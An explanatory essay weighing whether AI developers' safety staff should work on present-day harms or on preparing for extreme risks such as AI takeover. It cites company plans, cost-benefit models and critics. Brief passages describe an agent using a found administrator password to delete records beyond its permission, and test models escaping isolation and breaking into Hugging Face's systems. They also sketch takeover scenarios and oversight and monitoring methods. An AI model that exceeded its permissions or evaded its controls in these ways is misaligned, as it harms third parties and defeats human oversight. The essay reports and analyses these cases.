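# Should AI developers work on present-day harms, or only on what serves long-run safety or the business?

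## The decision a safety-focused developer faces

A few companies build the leading artificial intelligence (AI) models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. A safety-focused developer is one of these companies that says preventing an AI catastrophe is a main reason it exists. Its products already hurt some people, through bad advice or misuse, and its leaders expect later models to be dangerous on a far larger scale. Its safety staff cannot work on everything, so the company has to decide how much of their time to spend on present harms.

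Anthropic, the maker of Claude, fits the description most closely. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company also warned investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

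Anthropic builds and sells a technology it fears, a decision that *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier (the leading edge of what AI can do) than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Selling products keeps Anthropic at the frontier, and commercial success lets it do research on frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. *The Checklist* (2024), a personal account by Sam Bowman of what a company like Anthropic must get done, ranks staying near the frontier as "perhaps our top priority" for the current period, subject to safety constraints. Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, worries that a company that falls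 behind loses most of its chance to contribute. On this reasoning, a healthy business is a means to the safety goal, which is why a rule about safety work includes business reasons.

### What the safety staff do

Much of the work is alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend. This gets harder as tasks get longer and more complex. A person can check a short answer, but not every step of a week-long programming project, and a model can learn to earn a good score without doing the job properly. Bowman therefore treats "scalable oversight" as central to alignment research. The term refers to methods that let people supervise work too large to check by hand.

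Training may fail, so staff also build safeguards around the model. Programs called classifiers scan requests and answers for signs of harm, and monitoring systems look for patterns that show up only across many conversations. Bowman wants these safeguards to be strong enough to prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it.

Other staff test the result. Some attack their own company's systems to find weaknesses, which is called red-teaming, and others measure whether a model has dangerous abilities. Outsiders do part of this testing. In November 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The findings can be used in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's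 *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward).

Security staff protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can disable the model's safeguards. Policy staff draft proposals for governments and write the company's public commitments.

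OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, arranges much the same work by stage. During research, staff keep models in sealed test environments called sandboxes. When the company starts using a model internally, they test its alignment and watch its behaviour closely. At public release they add protections against misuse at scale, and afterwards they respond to incidents.

Developers can use most of these tools against small harms or enormous ones. Engineers who can build a classifier to detect fake sexual images could also build one to detect requests for help with a biological weapon. So the developer usually has to decide what one group of people works on next, and only sometimes which of two departments gets the money.

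### Present-day harm and extreme risk

Present-day harm is damage that AI systems already in use do to people now. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* mentions two cases: critics attacked Elon Musk's xAI because its Grok system let users alter images maliciously, and plaintiffs sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged self-harm. Other examples are fraud and biased decisions about loans or jobs.

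Extreme risk is the chance of a catastrophe as severe as AI systems, or a few people using them, taking power from governments. The definition follows Clymer (2025). *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* sets out a plan for Magma, an imaginary safety-focused company, and describes a data centre full of AI systems that are as able as human geniuses and run at a hundred times human speed. Within a few years, these systems might invent technologies that would otherwise have arrived in 2050 and gain an overwhelming military advantage. The systems might use that advantage to take power themselves, or the people who control them might use it to seize a country. Neither has happened, so the case for working on extreme risk relies on forecasts in a way that the case for working on self-harm or fraud does not.

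Many harms fall between these extremes. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A criminal who used such a model to attack hospitals would do far more damage than a chatbot's bad advice, but would not overthrow a government.

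Apart from size, the line between present-day harms and long-run safety is hard to draw because the same behaviour can matter to both. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Suppose a firm asks an agent to tidy a customer database. The agent lacks permission to delete records, so it uses an administrator's password it finds in an old file. Customers lose their data, which is a present-day harm. Getting round a limit that people have set is also the behaviour that would make a much more capable system a danger to everyone.

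A similar case occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The incident harmed another company, though the models were being tested internally rather than serving customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also lists the break-in among the signs of growing risk from more capable systems. The repair work could therefore reasonably be classed as addressing either a present harm or a future risk.

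### The restrictive rule and its two rivals

Stating the rule exactly requires three more terms. Safety resources are the staff, computing power and management attention a developer gives to safety. A mitigation is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Preparation is work done now against risks that only later, more capable systems will pose.

The restrictive rule runs as follows. The developer first brings every deployed system up to a safe baseline, the minimum level of safety that the system must reach whatever the company's other priorities. Beyond the baseline, the default is that safety resources go to extreme risk. A present-day harm gets further safety effort only on one of three grounds:

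1. the work helps the business;
2. the work spreads a culture of safety, inside the company or across the industry;
3. the work advances the long-term goal of preventing catastrophe.

The third ground depends heavily on transfer, the degree to which a mitigation developed on today's models still works on more capable ones.

Take a chatbot that already refuses open requests to write scam messages, and suppose that this is enough for the baseline. An engineer proposes to spend six months halving the scams that still get through. Under the restrictive rule she needs a further reason. Perhaps banks would pay for the improvement, or other developers would copy the standard. Perhaps a method that spots a disguised purpose across many conversations would also catch someone assembling a weapon piece by piece. If she can show nothing of the kind, the project does not get safety resources, however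 real the victims are. (A product team could still pay for it out of its own budget.)

One rival answer is that present-day harms deserve work for the sake of the people they hurt, and that the engineer need not connect her project to revenue or to the distant future. AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group that studies automated decision-making, takes this side when it criticises the resources going towards the risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its criticism is part of a longer dispute between the fields of AI ethics and AI safety.

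The other rival answer is that nobody can separate the two kinds of work as the rule requires. In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper replied to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had distinguished alignment from its near-term applications. Casper accepted Christiano's worry that people annoyed by over-cautious chatbots might turn against alignment itself, but rejected the general claim that existential safety work is separate from work on present systems. Someone who agrees with Casper may approve the scam project because learning to catch scams builds the same skill needed to catch other misuse. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a forum post from 2026, argues the opposite, that getting an AI product to do roughly what people ask is a much easier problem than making a superhuman mind safe.

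Definitions of AI safety do not settle which work a developer should do. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple account that a project counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They find it in tension with how many safety researchers and organisations talk. The scam filter and the defence against takeover both count as AI safety on that account, so a developer with one free engineer still has to choose between them.

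### Where the rule comes from

The three-part rule is a reconstruction. No known text states all of it, and some parts have much stronger published support than others.

Clymer's default comes closest to the view that developers should work only on what serves long-run safety or the business. One of his guidelines for Magma is to "spend most safety resources on preparation" rather than on the risks that current frontier systems pose. He allows two reasons for working on current systems, keeping good public relations and learning from real-world feedback, which correspond fairly well to the business and long-run safety grounds. But he describes the post as an informal summary of a worldview, not a polished recommendation, and he assumes that AI will be able to automate AI research by early 2028 at the latest.

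Clymer's default also applies only until AI software research goes more than about three times as fast with AI's help as without it. He measures from the systems of 2024 and calls the figure fairly arbitrary. After that, he thinks the risks of existing systems deserve a meaningful share of resources. By October 2026, Anthropic was telling investors, in a passage Nolan quotes, that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research. This suggests that Clymer's threshold may be near or already past, though it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

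Some companies stop their models from producing pornography or misleading images. In *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023), whose wife then worked at Anthropic, supports versions of this but mostly doubts that it is a key way to reduce the largest risks. When a company presents a decision as good for humanity, he often asks whether "just wanting to commercialize successfully" would justify it equally well. He also wants companies to practise making hard decisions now, such as whether to publish a research breakthrough. This gives some support to the culture ground, though his examples are not about repairing present-day harms.

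Bowman adds to the argument about culture when he describes Anthropic's safety commitments as a way of setting norms for the whole industry. He also writes of getting systems to "a minimal bar of safety and usefulness", the closest phrase to the baseline exception. But he is mainly concerned with catastrophic risk, and has in mind systems up to and including AI that could replace people in any remote job, so it is unclear whether his bar covers bad medical advice or fake images. The baseline is the part of the rule with the least published support. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence, expresses the attitude behind the default more loosely, saying that the goal is good long-term outcomes rather than to "prevent all harms from AI".

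### Why there is a choice to make

Safety resources are limited, so a developer cannot both prepare for an AI takeover and pursue every scam. Developers run short of different things at different times. Researchers with the right experience are scarce, and more money does not quickly produce more of them. The chips that run safety experiments could also train the next model or serve customers. Senior managers also have to approve releases and respond to incidents, and they can follow only a limited number of problems closely.

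Clymer compares the resulting decisions to three knobs on a machine. The first sets how fast the company advances its models' abilities at the expense of safety work. The second divides effort between future and current risks, and the restrictive rule is in effect a proposed setting for it. The third divides safety effort among projects such as security, research that other companies can use, and communication with governments.

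It is hard to tell from outside how much effort any company puts into present-day harms. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a report with new protections for teenagers on 30 October 2026 and a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads ten days later, but it doesn't show how many people worked on each. Published research offers a rough indication. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of papers from corporate AI labs dealt with high-stakes deployment issues such as misinformation, medical and financial uses, or errors in code, compared with 6% of academic papers. But papers are a poor measure of effort here, because an engineer who improves a scam filter seldom writes a paper about it.

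## The case for putting future risks first

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, Clymer's plan for the imaginary company Magma, comes closest to a worked-out argument for the rule's default. Magma's only objective is to minimise extreme risks, and it may do dangerous things to achieve that. Clymer leaves everything else out because he thinks a takeover is plausible enough to outweigh most ordinary considerations of cost and benefit, though the plan doesn't dismiss other harms as unimportant.

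### How the argument runs

Magma starts in early 2025, within a few months of the frontier. Clymer thinks AI will be able to automate AI research by early 2028 at the latest, and that better software alone might then produce vastly superhuman AI within a year. He also assumes that Magma doesn't know how hard it will be to make such systems safe. If the company knew that making them safe was extremely hard, an all-out effort to stop AI development would look more attractive.

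He defines two milestones on the way. The "first dangerous AI" is a system that would contribute more than about a 0.3% risk of extreme catastrophe if Magma cared only about advancing its models as fast as possible. A "superdangerous" AI would contribute more than 50% under the same condition. He thinks systems probably can't pose significant extreme risks before AI has sped up software research about threefold, which is also the point at which his advice changes.

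From this he reasons that today's extreme risks are low, both in absolute terms and compared with what is coming, so preparing for the later risks matters more than mitigating the existing ones. Suppose, for illustration, that this year's model has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe and a model three years from now will have a 10% chance. Halving the first risk would remove 0.005 percentage points, while cutting the second by just a hundredth of its size would remove 0.1 points, 20 times as much.

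In the same period, Clymer sets the speed knob close to its maximum and would not let safety work slow Magma by more than about 5%. He argues that a faster Magma gets more capable AI labour, more investment and more influence sooner, and that slowing down would probably not persuade anyone else to do the same. This leaves a fairly small safety effort to divide between current and future risks, which makes the division matter more.

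On the third knob, the mix of safety projects, Magma should favour work that has to start early. It should tell the public and governments about the risks, and prepare for a period when AI does most of the safety research. If AI made that research ten times faster for eight months, it would produce more than six years of progress, but a company that couldn't check the results would waste much of it. Magma should also prepare extreme security early, because chip makers need a long time to build protective features into hardware, and the government agencies best at breaking into companies would have to join the testing well before the danger arrives.

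Clymer's two exceptions, public relations and real-world feedback, also serve the single objective, and neither is based on an obligation to the people harmed today. He lists good public relations, along with revenue and investment, as a way to gain access to more powerful AI. Feedback from real use shows staff which mitigations work, so they can improve those mitigations over successive rounds.

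### Whether the danger lies mostly ahead

Clymer's judgement that extreme risks were low applied to early 2025. More recently, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do that, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down. But some of these abilities have begun to appear. The OpenAI models that got around their isolation controls and broke into Hugging Face were evading limits that people had set, and Astra's hacking abilities would have been an extreme case in 2025. A developer therefore has to reassess whether current risks are low with each new model, rather than rely on the judgement in Clymer's plan.

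The answer also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how likely various AI risks were to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. For harm to people who make decisions based on false beliefs, the average estimate was 12.8% (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 18.1%). Clymer would count a misinformation catastrophe only if it brought down governments, but a developer who counts it regardless can hardly call this decade's risks low.

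The other half of the premise, that risks will soon be far higher, rests on his short timetable. Early 2028 is now little more than a year away, and even people known for expecting fast progress have put the decisive change later. The non-profit AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. In November 2025, three of the scenario's writers gave their median dates for "strong AGI" in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with two of their critics. They defined strong AGI as systems that can do virtually everything top humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. Their dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035, all later than the ones they had given that April. The critics, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expected humans to outperform the best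 AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Strong AGI is a more demanding milestone than automated AI research, so the dates don't refute Clymer, but they suggest that a developer may have longer to prepare than Magma has. Policy could lengthen the time further. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Although a longer wait doesn't make the later risks smaller, it weakens the case for doing all the preparation now, because people who start in 2030 will know more about the systems they are preparing for.

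### Why waiting for evidence fails

Companies usually learn about a product's dangers by selling it and watching what goes wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the strategy of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, endorses this approach for most risks. Under what the paper calls "observe and mitigate", a developer should release a technology in stages, monitor it, collect reports of incidents and fix the problems that occur. Acting too early also has drawbacks. The paper notes that airline deregulation brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

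The approach fails for severe harms, which Shah and colleagues define as incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, because nobody can let one happen and then learn from it. Their strategy therefore covers only severe harms. The paper's precedent is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation before they tested a bomb. Shah and colleagues leave the exact threshold for severe harm to society, but they exclude anything that happens regularly, such as a fatal crash of a self-driving car.

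Researchers who act before the evidence arrives may spend years on a mitigation that turns out to be unworkable, out of proportion or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma. They respond by working now on risks from abilities they can already see coming, such as AI that carries out cyberattacks or does AI research. They defer the risks of superintelligence, and of systems whose goals drift as they reason, until more is known. Deferring is safe only if AI improves without large sudden jumps, so that people can see a deferred risk coming. Shah and colleagues assume that progress will be this smooth, though they allow that its overall pace may accelerate.

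Clymer's plan similarly ranks projects partly by how much they gain from an early start. Defending the world against other people's dangerous AI ranks low by this measure, because the defence will need AI about as powerful as the attacker's, and such AI could probably do much of the work itself. Clymer agrees that the future is hard to predict, but thinks companies may still need to plan rather than just improve safety as they go, because extreme risks may arrive with little warning and much of the work against them takes years. Together the two documents make a good case for *some* early preparation. They give less support to preparation in general, and a developer could easily assign its safety staff to problems that would be far easier to solve later.

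### From extreme risks to everyday harms

Clymer uses "existing risks" mainly to mean extreme risks from existing systems: the small chance that a current model causes a catastrophe, or helps someone else build a model that does. His argument compares that small chance with a larger one later. The comparison leaves out everyday harms such as scams, which are already happening and so can't be called low risks on the ground that they are unlikely. His plan therefore supports the restrictive rule only with an added premise about how much everyday harm a developer should accept for a given reduction in extreme risk. Magma doesn't need that premise, since its single objective gives everyday harm no weight of its own, but a real company that sells to millions of people has to decide how much to accept.

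Karnofsky doubts that limits on pornography and misleading images do much about the largest risks. In *What AI companies can do today to help*, he warns that, for those risks, the hype from seeing what a system can do could be more dangerous than the direct harm. Hype draws in money and incautious competitors, and leaves less time to prepare. If he is right, a company could filter every fake image its model produces and still increase the largest risks by launching an impressive product.

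Karnofsky also asks whether commercial motives alone would explain a decision. Customers want a model that avoids toxic language and usually does what they intend, so a company with no interest in preventing catastrophe would build one too. Karnofsky warns that such a model isn't necessarily good enough for the risks he worries about. One could go further than he does and argue that if sales would pay for the work anyway, safety staff who take it on may add very little. But that argument holds only for harms that customers notice and mind, and people whose faces end up in fake sexual images are often not customers.

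Neither Karnofsky nor Shah and colleagues say that present harms deserve little effort. Karnofsky judges only what is crucial for one class of risk, and Shah and colleagues say that the risks outside their scope are also important. They argue that a developer should fix ordinary harms as they appear and prepare for severe ones in advance, but they don't say how many people should do each.

### A break-even calculation

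Comparing the two kinds of work directly requires a common unit. Lives saved is the simplest, but it leaves out injuries, humiliation and lost money. It also leaves out who caused the harm and who owes what to whom, which matters to people who object to the rule on grounds of justice. The person-year figures below are invented to show how the comparison works and are not estimates.

Suppose one person working for a year on present-day harms saves 10 lives. With about 8 billion people alive, a person-year spent on extinction risk saves as many lives in expectation if it lowers the probability of extinction by 10 in 8 billion, or 1.25 in a billion. This is an absolute reduction, such as from 1% to 0.999999875%.

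The bar looks very low. Whether preparation meets it depends on how much a whole programme achieves. The table assumes a programme of 10,000 person-years and divides its effect equally among them.

| Total cut in extinction risk | Cut per person-year | Expected lives saved per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1,000 in a billion | 8,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 100 in a billion | 800 |
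| 0.00125 percentage points | 1.25 in a billion | 10 |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 0.1 in a billion | 0.8 |

Two people can agree on how large the risk is and still disagree about which work to put first. If one of them thinks that 10,000 person-years of preparation could cut the risk by a full percentage point, they will value it 800 times as much as the work on present harms. The other may think the same programme would achieve only a ten-thousandth of that reduction, and so prefer the work on present harms by more than ten to one.

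Public debate mostly concerns the size of the risk. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). He also says Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. A reader could take the lack of a plan as a reason to put many more people on the problem or as a sign that more people wouldn't know what to do, and the 10% estimate doesn't show which reading is right.

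#### Diminishing returns

The first people to work on a problem usually take the easiest gains. A model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones gives a convenient way to include this. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that effort can remove only part of the risk and that each further unit of effort removes less than the one before. Applied to staff time, the total cut in risk from *n* person-years is

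*R*(*n*) = *A* × (1 − e^(−*n*/*k*)),

where *A* is the most that any amount of work could remove and *k* sets how quickly the gains run out.

Let *A* be 0.5 percentage points and *k* be 10,000 person-years. The first person-year then saves about 4,000 lives in expectation. The gain from each additional person-year falls to the break-even point of 10 lives after roughly 60,000 person-years, when nearly all the removable risk has gone. If *A* is a hundred times smaller, the first person-year saves 40 lives and the break-even point comes after about 14,000. If *A* is smaller by another factor of five, the first person-year saves 8 lives, so on these numbers the developer should do no preparation.

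Jones finds the same pattern for society as a whole. He asks what share of national income people should give up to reduce existential risk from AI, counting only people now alive. In his formula, the ratio of mitigation spending to consumption is the product of three factors: how responsive the risk is to spending, how large the risk is, and how much people value their remaining years of life. Low values for all three give a ratio of 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. His fuller baseline assumes a 1% risk, half of which can be removed, and the best share is then 15.8% of national income. Gilson (2026), in a summary for Stanford's business school, reports that the average across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions was just over 8%. In about a third of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending didn't work.

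Jones weighs safety spending against ordinary consumption, so a developer can't use his percentages to decide how to divide a safety team. But his finding that large sums are easy to justify without counting future generations still applies. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about governments in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that a standard cost-benefit test justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. The break-even figure of 1.25 in a billion doesn't count future people either, and including them would lower it, perhaps enormously. However, an AI takeover might not kill everyone, and if it killed half of humanity, the figure would double to 2.5 in a billion.

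Work on present harms also has diminishing returns. The first engineer to work on fixing a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in a crisis might save far more than 10 lives, while the fiftieth might save far fewer. Since returns diminish for both kinds of work, it usually makes sense to do some of each, divided so that the last person-year spent on either does about the same good.

How much a developer gains by doing more of either kind of work depends on how much others are already doing. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says that research on matters such as bias and fairness outnumbers research on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. It also compares the more than 400 people Microsoft reported working on responsible AI in 2024 with perhaps 125 alignment researchers at all companies combined,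 though the second number is from a 2022 projection. If these figures are roughly right, preparing for future risks has more of its easy gains left. But corporate labs publish few papers on high-stakes deployment issues, so parts of the present-day work may be neglected too.

#### Doubt about the effect

Doubt about whether preparation will work at all changes the result less than one might expect. If the first person-year in the earlier example has only a one in ten chance of saving the 4,000 lives, and otherwise has no effect, the expected gain is still 400 lives. The chance would have to fall to one in 400 for work on present harms to do equally well.

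Doubt about whether the work helps or hurts weakens the case much more. Suppose a project will either lower the risk by the assumed amount or raise it by the same amount. For the project to match 10 lives, the chance that it helps has to be at least 50.125%, which nobody can tell from an even chance.

Some projects might backfire, and supporters of the default disagree about which ones. Clymer puts raising awareness of the risks at the top of Magma's list. Karnofsky generally doesn't think AI companies should try to get governments to pay more attention to AI. He fears people will conclude from such warnings that AI is powerful and frightening, so they had better be the ones to build it. Awareness work may be the best preparation there is if Clymer is right, but it may speed up the race if Karnofsky is.

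The weakest point in the calculation is that nobody could detect a change of 1.25 in a billion, even afterwards. The low threshold makes preparation look clearly better, but a developer has only its own judgement to go on when deciding whether preparation would meet it. With present harms, a developer can at least try to count the people its work has helped.

### Acting on a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think this kind of calculation should not guide policy. They expect AI to spread gradually and stay under human control, as electricity and the internet did. They call a risk speculative when the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and more measurements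 resolved the question. Nuclear war is different, they argue, because the uncertainty lies in how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

They class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes on a vast scale, as a speculative risk. The fear rests on assumptions about how people will build and use AI, which research may prove false. An agent that broke the law to get paperclips faster would fail in a minor job long before anyone gave it an important one. A system could behave well until it had gained power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for with AI's help.

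Their objection to the numbers is more general. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. An AI catastrophe has no record of similar cases and no precise model, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Those that Axios collected range from Yann LeCun's "a lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, who gives 10% to 20%, says that anyone offering such a number is making a wild guess. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the effects of acting are also uncertain, and that acting might even make things worse. They say that if AI is normal technology, harms such as entrenched discrimination, mass job losses and the decline of the free press become far more important than the catastrophic ones, the reverse of Clymer's ranking.

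The AI Futures Project replies that speculative risks can't be clearly separated from other risks. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. There is no precise model of the erosion of social trust either, though Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as a serious risk.

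Even if the line did hold, the AI Futures Project thinks it would be a mistake to set speculative risks aside. In early March 2020, some people saw the coronavirus spreading exponentially and expected a pandemic. Others said that this forecast relied on unproven assumptions and that very bad outcomes were rare. Waiting for certainty meant acting too late. The group thinks people who are very unsure whether a danger exists should not act as if they were certain it doesn't. A danger being far off doesn't excuse doing nothing either. Antibiotics would work better today if earlier generations had used them more sparingly.

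The reply works well against the sharp distinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor would need a better one to justify ignoring misalignment. The pandemic is a weaker argument, because it is a case where the people who worried turned out to be right. The group anticipates this objection, citing the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, and answers that it only wants people to use the best available tools for uncertain decisions. But the pandemic also had known countermeasures. Showing that a risk deserves attention doesn't show that another person-year of preparation would reduce it, which is what the developer needs to know. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the likelihood of AI catastrophe may make other causes relatively more attractive. Doubts about whether preparation works have the same effect.

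The dispute matters less for a developer's staffing than for legislation. Narayanan and Kapoor write for policymakers, and much of their case against acting early concerns restrictions on people's freedom. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they ask for stronger justification when a government limits what companies may release in order to prevent harms that haven't happened. A company that moves ten engineers from scam filters to alignment research restricts nobody's freedom, although the people the scams reach may be harmed as a result.

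The two sides are closer on the research than their titles suggest. In *Common Ground*, they agreed that alignment is unsolved, that it is important to invest in aligning both current and future systems, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. So the sceptics accept some preparation, but disagree with Clymer about whether it should take most of the safety effort. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider their whole thesis more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Clymer's timetable assumes that this will happen.

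## The case for working on present harms for their own sake

The break-even calculation left out who caused a harm and what they owe the people it hurt, and many objections to the restrictive rule start from that omission. A critic can accept that a year of preparation might save more lives than a year of work on scams, and still hold that a company's duties to the people it has hurt don't depend on that comparison.

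AlgorithmWatch takes roughly this position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter and that long-term risks deserve attention. But they reject multiplying a small probability of extinction by a vast number of future lives, because nothing that affects only present people can then count for as much. This criticism doesn't apply to Jones's calculation, since he counts only people now alive. Müller and Spielkamp also write that, on a view that puts rights first, violations of basic rights "cannot simply be outweighed by benefits elsewhere". That objection is harder for Jones to answer, because it applies however many lives he counts.

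### Owing repair to the people a product has hurt

A driver who injures a cyclist owes her the hospital bill, even if a malaria charity would save more lives with the money. Likewise, a developer whose chatbot gave someone dangerous advice in a crisis owes that person something, however large some later risk may be. A developer that asks only how to reduce harm can overlook this obligation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that proposals for accountability mainly seek justice for people whom AI has already harmed, which is a different goal from reducing harm.

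A defender of the rule can accept that developers owe something to the people they harm, but dispute how much. Cars and medicines still hurt some people even when their makers take reasonable care. Most people expect the makers to fix dangerous defects and compensate the victims, but not to keep spending until nobody gets hurt. Often someone else is also more responsible than the developer, as when a criminal uses a chatbot to write a scam and the company fails to stop him. And the rule limits only safety resources, so a company could pay compensation from its general funds without reassigning any engineers.

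The baseline exception covers the duty to fix defects if the company sets the baseline high enough. But it doesn't help someone hurt by a system that already meets the baseline, and no payment makes up for a death that more work would have prevented.

The duty also extends further than its advocates may want. By its own account, a safety-focused developer is building a technology that endangers everyone. If it owes care to the people its chatbot might hurt this year, it also owes care to the people its later models might kill, so preparing for those models is also a duty. This is probably the defender's best reply, because it accepts the critics' moral premise. But it doesn't show that preparation should get most of the effort, and many people would say that a duty to actual victims comes before protecting possible ones.

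### Harms to people who never agreed to them

People who lose money to scams, or whose faces appear in fake sexual images, had no say in the developer's decision to assign its engineers to other work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the complaint as one of "deferred justice", in which fairness for marginalised groups has to wait until someone has dealt with speculative future risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes this complaint globally, accusing wealthy people in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

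But nobody agreed to a risk of AI takeover either, and preparing for that risk protects the scam victim along with everyone else. Lack of consent alone is therefore not a reason to choose one kind of work over the other.

The complaint gets stronger when we compare how much each person stands to lose. In the break-even case, a person-year of work can either prevent 10 deaths from present-day harm or lower everyone's chance of dying by 1.25 in a billion. If the 10 deaths would have been among 100 million users, the work on present harms lowers each user's chance of dying by 1 in 10 million, which is 80 times as much. Someone who compares people one at a time, instead of adding up tiny gains across billions, will side with the users.

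On this view, the bar for preparation is 80 times higher, but preparation can still meet it. A programme of 10,000 person-years would have to cut extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points rather than 0.00125, and anyone who expects it to do so has no reason to change their mind.

A baseline can account for much of this argument if it limits the risk to each person. If the 10 deaths fell among a million teenagers in distress, each of them would face a risk of 1 in 100,000, which an average over all users wouldn't show. The limit would also have to protect people who never use the product, such as those shown in the fake images.

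### Who may rank society's risks

Müller and Spielkamp argue that a company makes a political choice when it puts avoiding extinction first. The choice can seem neutral because nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but they call this neutrality an illusion. In their view the company has passed over disputes about rights, justice and whose interests count, which belong to democratic institutions. When a developer treats fraud as less important than an AI takeover, unelected managers are making that decision.

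Expert opinion doesn't give the managers much support. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts gave dangerous capabilities a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, and false information 3.44. They did see more danger of catastrophe in dangerous capabilities, at 21.5% against 12.8% for false information. Those figures could justify giving dangerous capabilities more effort, but they hardly justify giving them nearly all of it.

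A defender can point out that any division of effort ranks the risks, even an equal one, and that a cancer charity needs no mandate to neglect heart disease. The comparison is weak, because a cancer charity doesn't cause heart disease. A more convincing reply is that public authorities should set the minimum every product must meet and leave the company free to choose above it. The argument for working on present harms loses much of its force if outsiders set that minimum, but very little if the developer sets its own.

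### Better evidence for present harms

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, whereas no AI takeover has occurred. Müller and Spielkamp, like Narayanan and Kapoor, complain that the probabilities for advanced AI are personal judgements. Present systems also make better research material because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to judge afterwards.

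The usual answer is that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before people should take it seriously. *Big bang, low bar* makes this point in response to a *Nature* editorial against "fearmongering" about AI doom. A defender can add that 1,000 incidents are evidence that harm occurs, but not that one more engineer would prevent it.

The second reply is fair, but when the remedies are compared, present-day work usually does better because its results are easier to count. This supports the narrower claim that a developer should hold a preparation project to a higher standard when nobody can check its results. The baseline doesn't settle this, because the question is what the next engineer should do once every system has met it.

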